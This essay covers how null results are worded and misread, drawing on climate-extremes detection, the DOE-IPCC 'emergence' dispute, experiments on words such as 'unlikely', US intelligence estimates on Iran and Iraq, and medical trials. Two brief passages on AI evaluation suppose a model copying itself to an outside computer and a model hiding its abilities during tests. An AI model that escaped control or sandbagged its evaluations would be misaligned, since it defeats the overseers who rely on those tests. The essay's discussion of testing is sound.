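A search for trends in rare events can miss a large change. Suppose a type of storm used to hit a coast once a decade on average, and warming has doubled the rate. Over forty years, we should expect eight storms instead of four. At the old rate, chance alone would produce eight or more storms just over 5% of the time and nine or more about 2% of the time, so a researcher using the conventional 5% cut-off needs to see at least nine. Only 41% of forty-year periods have that many at the doubled rate, so she would miss the doubling more often than not, even if she knew the old rate exactly and recorded every storm. If the rate had risen by a quarter, she would detect the increase only 7% of the time. If she initially thought a doubling and no change were equally probable, finding no significant increase should lower her probability of a doubling only from 50% to about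 38%.

Theory and computer models can supply some of what the records lack. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a draft report, *Critical Review of Impacts of GHG Emissions on the US Climate*, by five scientists known for disagreeing with mainstream climate research. In *Critique of Chapter 6 "Extreme Weather" in the DOE review* (2025), the hurricane researcher Kerry Emanuel agreed with them that detecting how hurricanes respond to climate change in short and imperfect records is extremely difficult, if not impossible. He objected that they then spent most of a chapter trying to do so without putting the attempt in the context of theory and models. Theory helps to set the prior, which matters most when the search is this weak.

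### "Not yet emerged"

Another part of the Department of Energy report led to a dispute over what a white cell in an IPCC table means. The table, in Chapter 12 of the IPCC's 2021 report, shows whether a signal of climate change has "emerged" for each climate hazard it lists, or should emerge by 2050 or 2100. Roger Pielke Jr., in *What the IPCC Actually Says About Extreme Weather*, took the table's many white cells to mean that a signal has not emerged or that scientists do not expect it to. He listed twelve hazards with no signal so far, including river floods, heavy rain, drought, tropical cyclones and hail. But a reader can't tell from a white cell alone whether the records were good enough to show a signal if there was one.

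The blog post *Emergence of Climate Impact Factors in IPCC Assessments* (2024) rebuts the social media version of the claim, that even the IPCC accepts that most extreme weather is not getting more frequent or severe. The Department of Energy's report then concluded from the same table that scientists cannot yet attribute changes in "most extreme weather types" to human influence. It noted that Chapter 11 of the IPCC report described growing evidence of human influence on extreme rainfall, droughts and tropical cyclones, and explained the difference by saying that two groups of experts had presumably come to different conclusions.

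The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2025), in *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?*, answered that the two chapters address different questions. Chapter 11 is about detection (whether some measure of the weather has shifted by more than chance would explain) and attribution (what caused the shift). Emergence is a stricter test, because the shift must also be large compared with natural variation. Chapter 11 concluded that human influence is "likely" responsible for most of the observed intensification of heavy rain over land. The Department's report, citing the table, reported "no evidence of emergence" for hazards including heavy rain.

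Suppose, for illustration, that a measure of extreme weather varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one unit, and that each year is independent of the last. The average of thirty years then has a standard error of about 0.18 units, so a shift of 0.36 units from a known earlier average is statistically significant. On one common definition, a signal emerges only when the shift reaches one standard deviation, which here is one unit. If the thirty-year average rises by 0.2 units a decade, scientists can detect the change after 18 years, but the signal doesn't emerge until year 50. During the 32 years in between, a report that the signal has "not yet emerged" would be correct, but a reader who took it to mean "no change" would be wrong. If the measure follows a bell curve, a value that used to occur once a century would already be more than three times as common when the shift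 is half a unit.

Pielke Jr. replied the same day in *Bunk from the Brink*. He pointed out that Dessler had defined emergence as the point where the average exceeds the largest pre-industrial value, which is not the IPCC's definition. This was an error, and Dessler corrected it to refer to the standard deviation. Pielke's larger argument was that detection and emergence are the same concept for past climate, because the IPCC defines emergence as the time when a signal is "statistically detected to emerge from the background noise", and that the two chapters therefore agree. He would have changed the Department's sentence only slightly, to say that scientists cannot yet detect or attribute changes in most extremes *with high confidence*.

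The IPCC's text gives Pielke some support. The passage he quotes from Chapter 12 allows two tests for emergence. The signal can exceed a threshold, usually a measure of natural variability, or the distribution of values can differ significantly from that of an earlier period. The second test is close to ordinary detection. But if emergence and detection were the same, heavy rain could not be blank in one chapter and "likely" due to human influence in the other. Adding "with high confidence" does not resolve the conflict, because under the 2010 guidance a likelihood stated without a confidence level implies high confidence. *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* (2025), a post on Ken Rice's blog And Then There's Physics, also reports that one of the IPCC report's coordinating lead authors posted a comment consistent with Dessler's account.

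Dessler is therefore right that "not emerged" does not imply "not attributable". The heavy rain example alone does not refute the Department's claim about *most* types of extreme weather. Refuting that claim would require checking each type in Chapter 11. The IPCC could have prevented much of the confusion by printing the detection result beside the emergence result. An entry such as "increase detected, human influence likely, still within natural variability" would have been difficult to cite as "no change". The Chapter 12 passage that Pielke quotes warns that changes within natural variability can have an impact, but a picture of the table does not include that warning.

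The Department of Energy report takes a similar step with the heatwave of June 2021 in western North America, which broke century-old records by as much as 9°F. World Weather Attribution, a group that estimates the effect of climate change on individual events, had called such heat virtually impossible without human-caused warming. The report cites later research that recommended low confidence in the group's figures. It concludes that rare weather conditions caused the heatwave and that global warming had not made those conditions more probable. Doubts about the size of an increase cannot show that the increase was zero, so this conclusion needs separate evidence about the weather pattern. Even with that evidence, people could still have influenced the heat, and the same passage cites an estimate that human activity had raised daily maximum temperatures by about 1.4 to 1.8°F.

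These readings mattered because, according to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025), the report informed the Environmental Protection Agency's planned repeal of the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions. More than 80 people contributed to *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), a critique of over 430 pages edited by Dessler and Kopp. Steve Koonin, one of the Department's five authors, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such critiques "at most add detail and nuance". But the difference between "not yet large" and "not attributable" is more than nuance, because a regulator could reasonably act on the first and not on the second.

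Counting the hurricanes that strike a coast is also only one way to look for change. In the same chapter as the disputed table, the IPCC advised planners that tropical cyclones may become more intense even if their number stays the same. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports that better methods and data have raised confidence in the results for single events over the past decade, for some types of weather. Statements of low confidence should therefore be dated, because the evidence can improve while people keep quoting the old assessment.

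### How readers interpret probability words

Psychologists and climate researchers have run experiments on how people interpret probability words in weather and climate forecasts. None of the experiments described here tested a sentence such as "we found no evidence", and none was about AI, so they can only suggest how readers might interpret such a sentence in a report on AI risk.

Patt and Schrag tested whether the severity of an event changes how people use and read these words. They gave each of 152 science undergraduates at Boston University one of four questions, with about 38 students per question. Half of the students played a television forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance of happening and had to pick one of the IPCC's seven terms to describe that chance. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to pick a percentage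 range. The event was either a hurricane hitting land near Boston with winds of over 100 miles an hour or a few early snow flurries.

The forecasters tended to choose words implying a higher probability for the hurricane, although "unlikely" was the most common choice for both events. The viewers' most common estimate was lower for the hurricane (1–10%) than for the flurries (10–33%). Patt and Schrag found the combination reassuring for everyday speech, because speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners correct for it. But IPCC authors have to use the same word for the same probability however bad the event is. If readers still correct for exaggeration, they will underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

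Severity may not explain the whole difference, because the students may have thought that one event was more common. Patt and Schrag cite earlier work in which people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Whatever the cause, the same phrase led to lower estimates for the more dangerous event. Mastrandrea and colleagues mentioned this problem in the 2010 guidance but kept a scale that ignores severity.

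Authors can also mislead readers by leaving out improbable disasters. Patt had earlier compared how assessments treated a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would be very unlikely but have enormous consequences. Large assessments that aimed for consensus, such as the IPCC's, were less likely to provide information about it than smaller ones. Patt and Schrag suggest that large groups find it hard to agree on such events and may fear that discussing them will only cause conflict. But a reader who assumes that an IPCC report covers everything important may take an omission to mean that the IPCC is confident the event won't happen.

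The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found a different distortion in studies published in 2009, 2012 and 2014. The 2014 study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries. Readers' estimates were closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC's definitions, so they read "very unlikely" as more probable than the IPCC intended and "very likely" as less probable. The distortion was smaller when the text gave numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

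For an improbable catastrophe, readers' tendency to interpret probability words as closer to 50% raises their estimates, while their correction for severity lowers them. A writer can't rely on these errors to cancel out, but can easily reduce at least the first by putting the numerical probability in the sentence. A definition in a footnote is less useful because people who read the sentence in a news story or social media post won't see it.

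### Negative phrasing

A phrase can convey roughly the right probability but still draw readers' attention to the wrong outcome. *Negative phrasing* draws attention to an event not happening. "Unlikely" does this, while "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will happen, although both could mean 20%. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared the two kinds of wording in eight experiments with 4,150 people.

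In the second experiment, 481 UK residents completed four tasks with either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They first said what probability the phrase conveyed. Then they completed a sentence about a possible flood by choosing one of two reasons, such as the area being close to the river or far from it. They also imagined a scientist using the phrase about a temperature rise in a television discussion, and judged whether the scientist agreed with the other speakers. Using a chart of 200 model results that ranged from 50 to 90 centimetres, they chose a figure to complete a sentence about sea-level rise.

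| Result | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability conveyed | 24% | 19% |
| Gave a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model showed | 60% | 11% |

People gave "unlikely" the slightly higher probability, but nearly all of them explained it by giving a reason the flood would not happen. The sea-level result may be the most relevant to research that finds nothing. Most people thought "unlikely" suited an outcome that none of the 200 models had produced, and those who had read the chart correctly thought this as often as those who hadn't. They apparently used the word for an outcome the evidence did not support, even though they had also said it meant about a one-in-four chance.

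The design probably enlarged some of these differences. Participants had only two reasons to choose from, and people tend to imagine a television discussion as an argument. In the third experiment, Juanchich and colleagues therefore put the forecasts into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. Participants again expected less agreement when the forecast said "unlikely", much less for warming in Australia but only slightly less for declining rainfall in Africa.

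The fifth experiment, with 802 people, presented the forecast as the IPCC's own. Readers of "it is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C" estimated on average that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree. The average was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rewording the forecast as "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C" didn't help, as the average was 40. The word "not" may have been the problem, because a "likely" version without it did better than its "unlikely" counterpart in the fourth experiment. The comparison with the numerical version is not quite exact, since the IPCC's "unlikely" now begins at 0% rather than 10%.

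People's existing beliefs also affect these estimates. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, negative phrasing reduced perceived agreement about temperature when the forecast concerned a smaller rise than participants expected, but made no significant difference when it concerned a larger one. A possible explanation is that someone who already expects 3°C of warming thinks few scientists would call it unlikely. Readers may take "unlikely" as a sign that scientists disagree mainly when they already think the event will happen.

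One finding counts against the idea that negative phrasing makes readers complacent. In the fifth experiment, people rated their concern about the consequences of climate change on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average rating was 2.64 after reading "unlikely" and 2.66 after "a small probability", and ratings did not differ significantly among the four wordings. With about 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two wordings runs from about −0.17 to +0.21 points, so a large effect on concern is improbable, at least after reading a single sentence.

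Juanchich and colleagues nevertheless cite the fifth experiment when they argue that people may take a negatively worded hazard lightly. The experiment's data on attention support this argument better than its data on concern do. Only 34% of readers thought that the "unlikely" forecast drew attention to the possibility of reaching 3°C, compared with 75% for "a small probability".

One participant suggested that concern might not fall because negative wording could itself cause alarm, by sounding as if the speaker were denying how serious the problem was. In the sixth experiment, Juanchich and colleagues instead asked how much concern and action the statement *aimed* to trigger. "Unlikely" then scored significantly lower, for both temperature and rainfall. But the new question measures what readers think the writer wants from them, so the answers do not overturn the earlier result about how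 worried readers were.

People may act differently from how they report feeling. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer-game experiment in which players were less likely to evacuate an area if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that it had "a small probability". They recommend positive wording for improbable outcomes that have scientific evidence behind them, but accept negative wording for unsupported claims that readers can disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. Their advice is harder to apply after a search with little detection power, because such a search gives a writer no good reason to encourage readers either to take the outcome seriously or to dismiss it.

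## Intelligence analysis: estimative terms and the 2007 estimate on Iran

Unlike climate scientists, intelligence analysts study governments that try to hide the evidence. An analyst who finds no sign of a weapons programme has to decide whether there isn't one or whether it is well hidden. US intelligence agencies give their joint answers to such questions in National Intelligence Estimates, whose text their representatives negotiate line by line. They have been arguing about the wording since at least 1951.

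### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for (*Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent, 1964). Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the wording. The board had already issued 28 other estimates.

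Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign odds to words. Their first chart had eleven steps, which they decided were finer than intelligence data could support. The second had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each give or take 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible, and for which the evidence supported no odds. Analysts were never to modify the word. "Serious possibility" broke this rule by implying odds without stating them.

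Kent also noticed the effect of negative phrasing, about sixty years before the climate experiments on "unlikely". He warned in a footnote that an analyst who calls a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than she intends. He thought a 30% chance of an important event was highly significant and needed a few more words to convey properly.

The chart never became a standard part of the estimates. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression and that many readers would ignore the definitions. Kent admitted they had a point about the readers. He also complained that officials would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" as an answer and threatened to get their figures from someone who knew less.

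### The present scale

US intelligence analysts now have an official scale that matches terms of likelihood to percentage ranges. It appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The scale has two sets of terms, and analysts may use either, but the office strongly discourages mixing them.

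| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges touch only at their ends, so an analyst who writes "unlikely" means a chance of at least 20%, whereas the IPCC uses the word for any chance of 33% or less. The two definitions overlap only between 20% and 33%. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, which is another reason to print the number beside the word. The intelligence scale also has no term for a chance below 1%, which is a problem when describing catastrophes that matter even at one in a thousand.

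The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they have to write something like "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because our only source left the country in March." This makes it harder for a reader to take "low confidence" to mean "improbable". Analysts should also, where appropriate, name the developments that would change their judgement, much as AI Impacts did in its lists. ODNI's standard of accuracy includes whether the reader receives the message the analyst meant to send, so a true sentence that most readers misunderstand doesn't meet it.

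### "May" and "cannot rule out"

In 2007, the National Intelligence Council's estimates came with a page of definitions headed "What We Mean When We Say". *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA, reprints the page from that year's estimate on Iran. The Council defined "unlikely" and "remote" as a less than even chance, and added that they "do not imply that an event will not occur". "Might" and "may" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, generally because information was missing or fragmentary. "We cannot rule out" meant that an event was unlikely or remote, but worth mentioning because its consequences would be serious.

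The Council therefore used "may" when the evidence was too weak to judge how likely an event was, and "cannot rule out" when an event was improbable but would have serious consequences. Reports on AI risk often merge the two. When an AI developer writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it could mean that its tests were too weak to tell, or that good tests made the ability improbable but the harm would be severe. In the example of the model that might copy itself to an outside computer, a team that had tried a few prompts for an afternoon would have to write, in the Council's vocabulary, that the model "may" be able to do this. A team whose strong search had lowered the probability from 30% to 4% could write that it "cannot rule this out". Readers of the first report should ask for better tests, while readers of the second should ask whether 4% is acceptable.

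The official meaning of "cannot rule out" differs from the ordinary one. Taken literally, the phrase fits any probability above zero, even 90%. The Council partly solved this in the Iran estimate by putting a clearer sentence first. It judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material for a nuclear weapon, then wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had acquired a weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad. A reader who saw both sentences could work out that the Council thought this improbable, even without the definitions.

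### The first clause on Iran

In 2005 the agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. By June 2007 the Council had nearly finished a draft that largely repeated this, but new intelligence arrived. According to Treverton, analysts checked repeatedly whether Iran had planted it, and wrote an annex on other ways to interpret it. The final estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. On 27 November 2007 the heads of the agencies approved it as a secret document for senior officials who knew the subject well. They put the biggest change at the top, in keeping with new rules on highlighting changed judgements.

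President George W. Bush decided within days to publish the key judgements, partly because he expected them to leak. They began with the high-confidence judgement that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote limited "program" to designing and building a weapon and to covert work on uranium. It excluded Iran's declared civil work on converting and enriching uranium. The second half of the opening sentence added, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

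The footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the activity that worried governments most. Bomb design is well understood, and a country's progress towards a bomb depends mainly on how fast it can accumulate enriched uranium or plutonium. The UN Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and had then imposed sanctions, but Iran was still enriching. The estimate's forecast of when Iran could have enough uranium for a weapon, probably between 2010 and 2015, had hardly changed. Treverton points out that the key judgements contained no explanation of how much Iran's progress depended on this material.

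Public reaction focused almost entirely on the first clause, and people took the agencies' confident negative statement about weapon design as one about the Iranian nuclear threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush wrote that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, began his press briefing with Iran's covert programme, but reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years and why the president had exaggerated the threat.

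Senior officials repeated the statement many times up to early 2012, and later information tended to confirm it. Bad evidence therefore can't explain the confusion, which makes the case unusually useful.

Most readers also missed a qualification about how well the agencies could detect weapons work. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Council and the Department of Energy had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its *entire* weapons programme. The agencies also had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. Critics asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt, and the Council was unsure that it would notice quickly. The lack of any sign of a restart was therefore much weaker evidence than the opening "high confidence" might suggest.

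### Where to put the limits

Treverton concludes that the estimate's introductory *scope statement*, a note on what a finding covers and leaves out, should have opened with a "flashing light warning" that the estimate did not cover Iran's civil nuclear work. The actual note described the estimate as an assessment of "the status of Iran's nuclear program", which made the misreading more likely. Treverton would have preferred an estimate of how much to worry about all of Iran's nuclear activities, since that was what officials wanted to know. He also advises analysts to write key judgements assuming they will become public. By the time Bush decided to publish, Hadley felt unable to change the text, because members of Congress could compare it with the secret version and accuse the White House of manipulation.

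A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts most of the blame on journalists. On the day the estimate came out, its author read the first sentence and its footnote on his phone, and told an audience that evening that the coverage was at least mildly misleading. He suggests that reporters could be expected to read one footnote in about three pages of text.

Most people never saw the three pages of the 2007 estimate on Iran, only a headline without the footnotes. When officials in Sherman Kent's time insisted on tables of figures that were largely guesswork, analysts printed a warning in red on the tables themselves, in case someone separated them from the text. In the 1970s a Pentagon official complained that analysts still buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes and annexes. Readers are least likely to miss a limit when it is part of the main claim. The National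 Intelligence Council could have written, "Iran stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003 but is still enriching uranium, which is the slower step towards a bomb." A newspaper could still have quoted only half of that sentence, but an editor would have had to cut the rest deliberately.

### The opposite error on Iraq

The Council had taken such care over the Iran estimate because of its 2002 estimate on Iraq, which was wrong in the other direction. Analysts had earlier made a mistake of the more familiar kind. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme there. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been far closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005,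 found that this discovery strongly influenced the agencies for years afterwards.

US intelligence agencies had overcorrected by the time of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). In it, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects, and judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid them so well. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

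According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, Senate investigators reviewed some 45,000 pages of documents and found no unambiguous intelligence that Iraq was still producing illicit weapons. Analysts had attributed the shortage of evidence to Iraqi deception. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to suspect, given Iraq's history, that it had kept some weapons. But the suspicion grew so strong that analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

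The clearest example is a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they counted evidence both for and against it as support.

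Concealment makes a search less likely to find weapons, so an analyst who gives Iraq an 80% chance of having them can stay close to that figure after a weak search fails. She should go above it only if she has separate evidence of hiding that would be less likely if there were nothing to hide. If ten independent searches all fail, each with a 20% chance of finding any weapons that exist, her estimate should fall to 30%. If she believes that Iraq could defeat all ten in the same way, she can treat them as one search and stay at about 76%, but she should tell her readers that she is relying on Iraq's past behaviour. The Commission complained that analysts did not tell policymakers how thin their evidence was. Researchers who suspect an AI model of hiding its abilities during tests could make the same mistake, and should say beforehand which result would count as evidence that it is not hiding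 them.

One agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR), worded its doubts well. It wrote in a dissent that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. This resembles the AI Impacts sentence on sudden progress, but INR also told readers how to interpret it, adding that Iraq "may be doing so" and that the evidence was inadequate to support such a judgement. It refused to predict when Iraq might get a weapon. On the tubes, where it had positive evidence, it made a stronger claim, calling another use, probably artillery rockets, "far more likely". INR was wrong, however, to believe that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities.

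The public had even less chance of seeing the uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the secret estimate and the version that the CIA published a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. In the secret estimate, analysts wrote of Iraq's efforts that "we judge that we are seeing only a portion". The published version, as the British Iraq Inquiry quotes it, has "Baghdad hides large portions", which presents the analysts' judgement about the limits of their own knowledge as a fact about Iraq's behaviour.

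### Waffle words

The Iran estimate's careful vocabulary had critics too. Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, examined six published estimates in *Part 9 -- Waffle Words And Intel-Speak* (2008), a post on his blog, Sources and Methods. He found about as many sentences with words such as "could", "might" and "cannot rule out" as with words that convey a probability, and in the Iran estimate the numbers were equal. He wrote that decision-makers call words like "could" "waffle words" and often believe that analysts use them mainly to protect themselves. Because anything *could* happen, officials have to work out the probability themselves, and the analyst can claim afterwards to have given a warning. In *Part 10 -- The Problem With "If"* (2008), he recommended that analysts restrict or drop even the rarer "we cannot dismiss".

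Wheaton wanted analysts to commit to an estimate and attach a confidence level, as in "we assess with low confidence" that something "will likely" happen. He is right that they can do better than "cannot rule out". If they believe an event is improbable but grave, they can write "very unlikely (5–20%), but serious enough to plan for", which readers can understand without a page of definitions. His case against "may" is weaker. Kent kept "possible" for situations in which analysts had no basis for choosing odds, and wanted them to use it sparingly so that it would prompt officials to make contingency plans. In those situations, "likely, with low confidence" would be misleading if "unlikely, with low confidence" fitted the evidence equally well. As a reader commented under Wheaton's post, it is sometimes better just to answer "don't know".

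In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton also objected that the Iran estimate often gave a confidence level with no likelihood. The Council judged "with high confidence" that Iran *will not* be capable of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. That could mean a 99% chance or an 85% chance backed by good sources. The opening clause on the 2003 halt also gives no likelihood. Wheaton cites a student's thesis on forty years of estimates, in which statements with probability words proved right about 75% of the time and those with words of certainty only about half the time. These figures suggest that readers should not take "will not" at face value. They don't show that using probability words improves forecasts, because analysts may have used the two styles for different kinds of question.

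### Low confidence in something probable

In *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis (2008) questioned a different sentence, in which the Council assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. He asked how evidence that deserves little confidence could make something probable rather than merely plausible. He suspected that officials mostly took such language as permission to disregard the estimate.

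One answer is that a base rate alone can make something probable or improbable. If two-thirds of the ships from a port carry contraband, the next one probably does too, but a customs officer should have low confidence in that judgment until she has searched the ship.

The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, gives a more general reply in a paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024. It describes probability and confidence as "distinct but related". An analyst can plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and have moderate confidence in that judgment, but it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade and have low confidence in it.

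The extremes are different because, as with an empty search, an analyst's present probability must equal the average of her possible later ones. If she is at 65%, new information can have up to a 70% chance of lowering her estimate to 50% or less. If she is at 97%, that chance can be at most 6%. The same limit applies to small probabilities, which matters more for reports of finding nothing. A researcher who gives a dangerous ability a 3% probability must also think that better tests have at most a 6% chance of raising her estimate to 50% or more. If neither her own tests nor a base rate justifies that belief, she should not write "remote".

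Lewis is therefore wrong that the pairing makes no sense, but right that the two scales aren't independent. His worry about how officials use "low confidence" also remains. A National Intelligence University paper reports that senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence, which led to guidance in 2013 and then to the rule in the 2015 directive. It found that the confusion continued, with agencies still disagreeing on what should determine a confidence level and many analysts seeming to choose "moderate" by default. The paper raises the question of whether the agencies should keep using confidence levels.

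*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) describes an earlier trial that had suggested the same thing. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency added a percentage for probability and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources to some of its judgements. It then surveyed 750 readers, of whom only 128 (17%) replied. Most of those liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. The survey did not measure how well readers understood either one.

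## Medicine and public health: three ways to say no effect was found

Intelligence analysts can rarely calculate their chance of noticing a hidden weapons programme, but medical researchers can estimate a trial's detection power in advance, because they choose how many patients it will have and what it will measure. They still often report a *null result*, meaning no statistically significant difference, as if it showed that a treatment doesn't work.

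### One interval, wide or narrow

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take a placebo. Fourteen die in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group. The death rate is six percentage points lower with the drug, but the difference is not statistically significant.

This result rules out little. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16 percentage points fewer deaths to 4 points more, so the drug might prevent most of the deaths or cause a few extra ones. The method used to calculate such an interval produces a range that contains the true effect in about 95% of studies. Even a drug that halved the death rate, from 20% to 10%, would produce a significant result in only about half of trials this size.

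Now suppose each group has 10,000 patients, with 1,990 deaths on the drug and 2,000 on the placebo. The difference is again not significant, but the interval runs only from 1.2 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.0 more. If doctors had decided beforehand that a change of less than two points was too small to matter, this trial would support "little or no difference". That threshold is a judgment, and doctors might reasonably object to it, since a drug that saved 12 lives per thousand patients would still fit the interval.

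In a short note in the BMJ in 1995, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland objected to calling non-significant trials "negative". One of their examples was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. According to Altman and Bland, this gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the researchers were looking for was real. A trial of two identical treatments also has about a 5% chance of a significant result, so the non-significant result was almost no evidence against that difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

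Their other example shows the harm this mistake can do. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blamed the many non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment. Their note's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", fits trials this small.

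### How often researchers make the mistake

Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Each article mentioned a non-significant finding in its discussion section. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 81% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only about 5% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

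The 81% is probably somewhat high. It includes sentences such as "there was no difference between participants in the intervention group and the control group", which some authors may have meant only as a description of their sample. If an article contained several statements, the coders chose the one they thought most revealing, which was very often a mistaken one. Pairs of coders also initially disagreed on a fifth of the statements. A safer figure is 58%, the share of articles that claimed there was no effect in people generally, as in "men do not have more self-control than women".

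Readers who see only a title may be misled more often. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found 44 article titles based on non-significant results, and 37 of them claimed there was no effect.

Null results in medicine are often more informative because the trials can be very large. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined all 207 original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. About a fifth reported a null result for a main outcome. A reanalysis of 43 such results found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and that larger trials generally provided stronger evidence. Results reported as "not significant" therefore ranged from near-proof that a treatment didn't work to almost no information about it.

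Researchers can also claim too little. Around 2010, virologists were testing reports that a virus called XMRV was linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. One team examined blinded samples, found no infection, and put "Absence of evidence" in the title of its paper. A retrovirus specialist called this title too modest in *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* and wrote that the team had found "firm evidence of absence". When researchers understate a result like this, other scientists may spend years looking for an effect that a good study has already shown to be very improbable.

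### The GRADE sentences

A systematic review collects all the studies of a question and summarises them. Reviewers need wording for null results that distinguishes between the two trials in the example above. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) recommends standard sentences on behalf of the GRADE working group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence. It warns that phrases such as "no evidence to support" and "insufficient evidence" can confuse readers. Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, has adopted this approach, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*.

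Reviewers first rate their certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the confidence interval is wide, if the studies were badly run or contradict each other, if the patients or outcomes differ from those of interest, or if researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished. Then they judge whether the best estimate of the effect is large, moderate, small but important, or too small to matter. For effects in the last group, the sentences are:

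| Certainty | Recommended wording |
|---|---|
| High | X results in little to no difference in the outcome |
| Moderate | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X |

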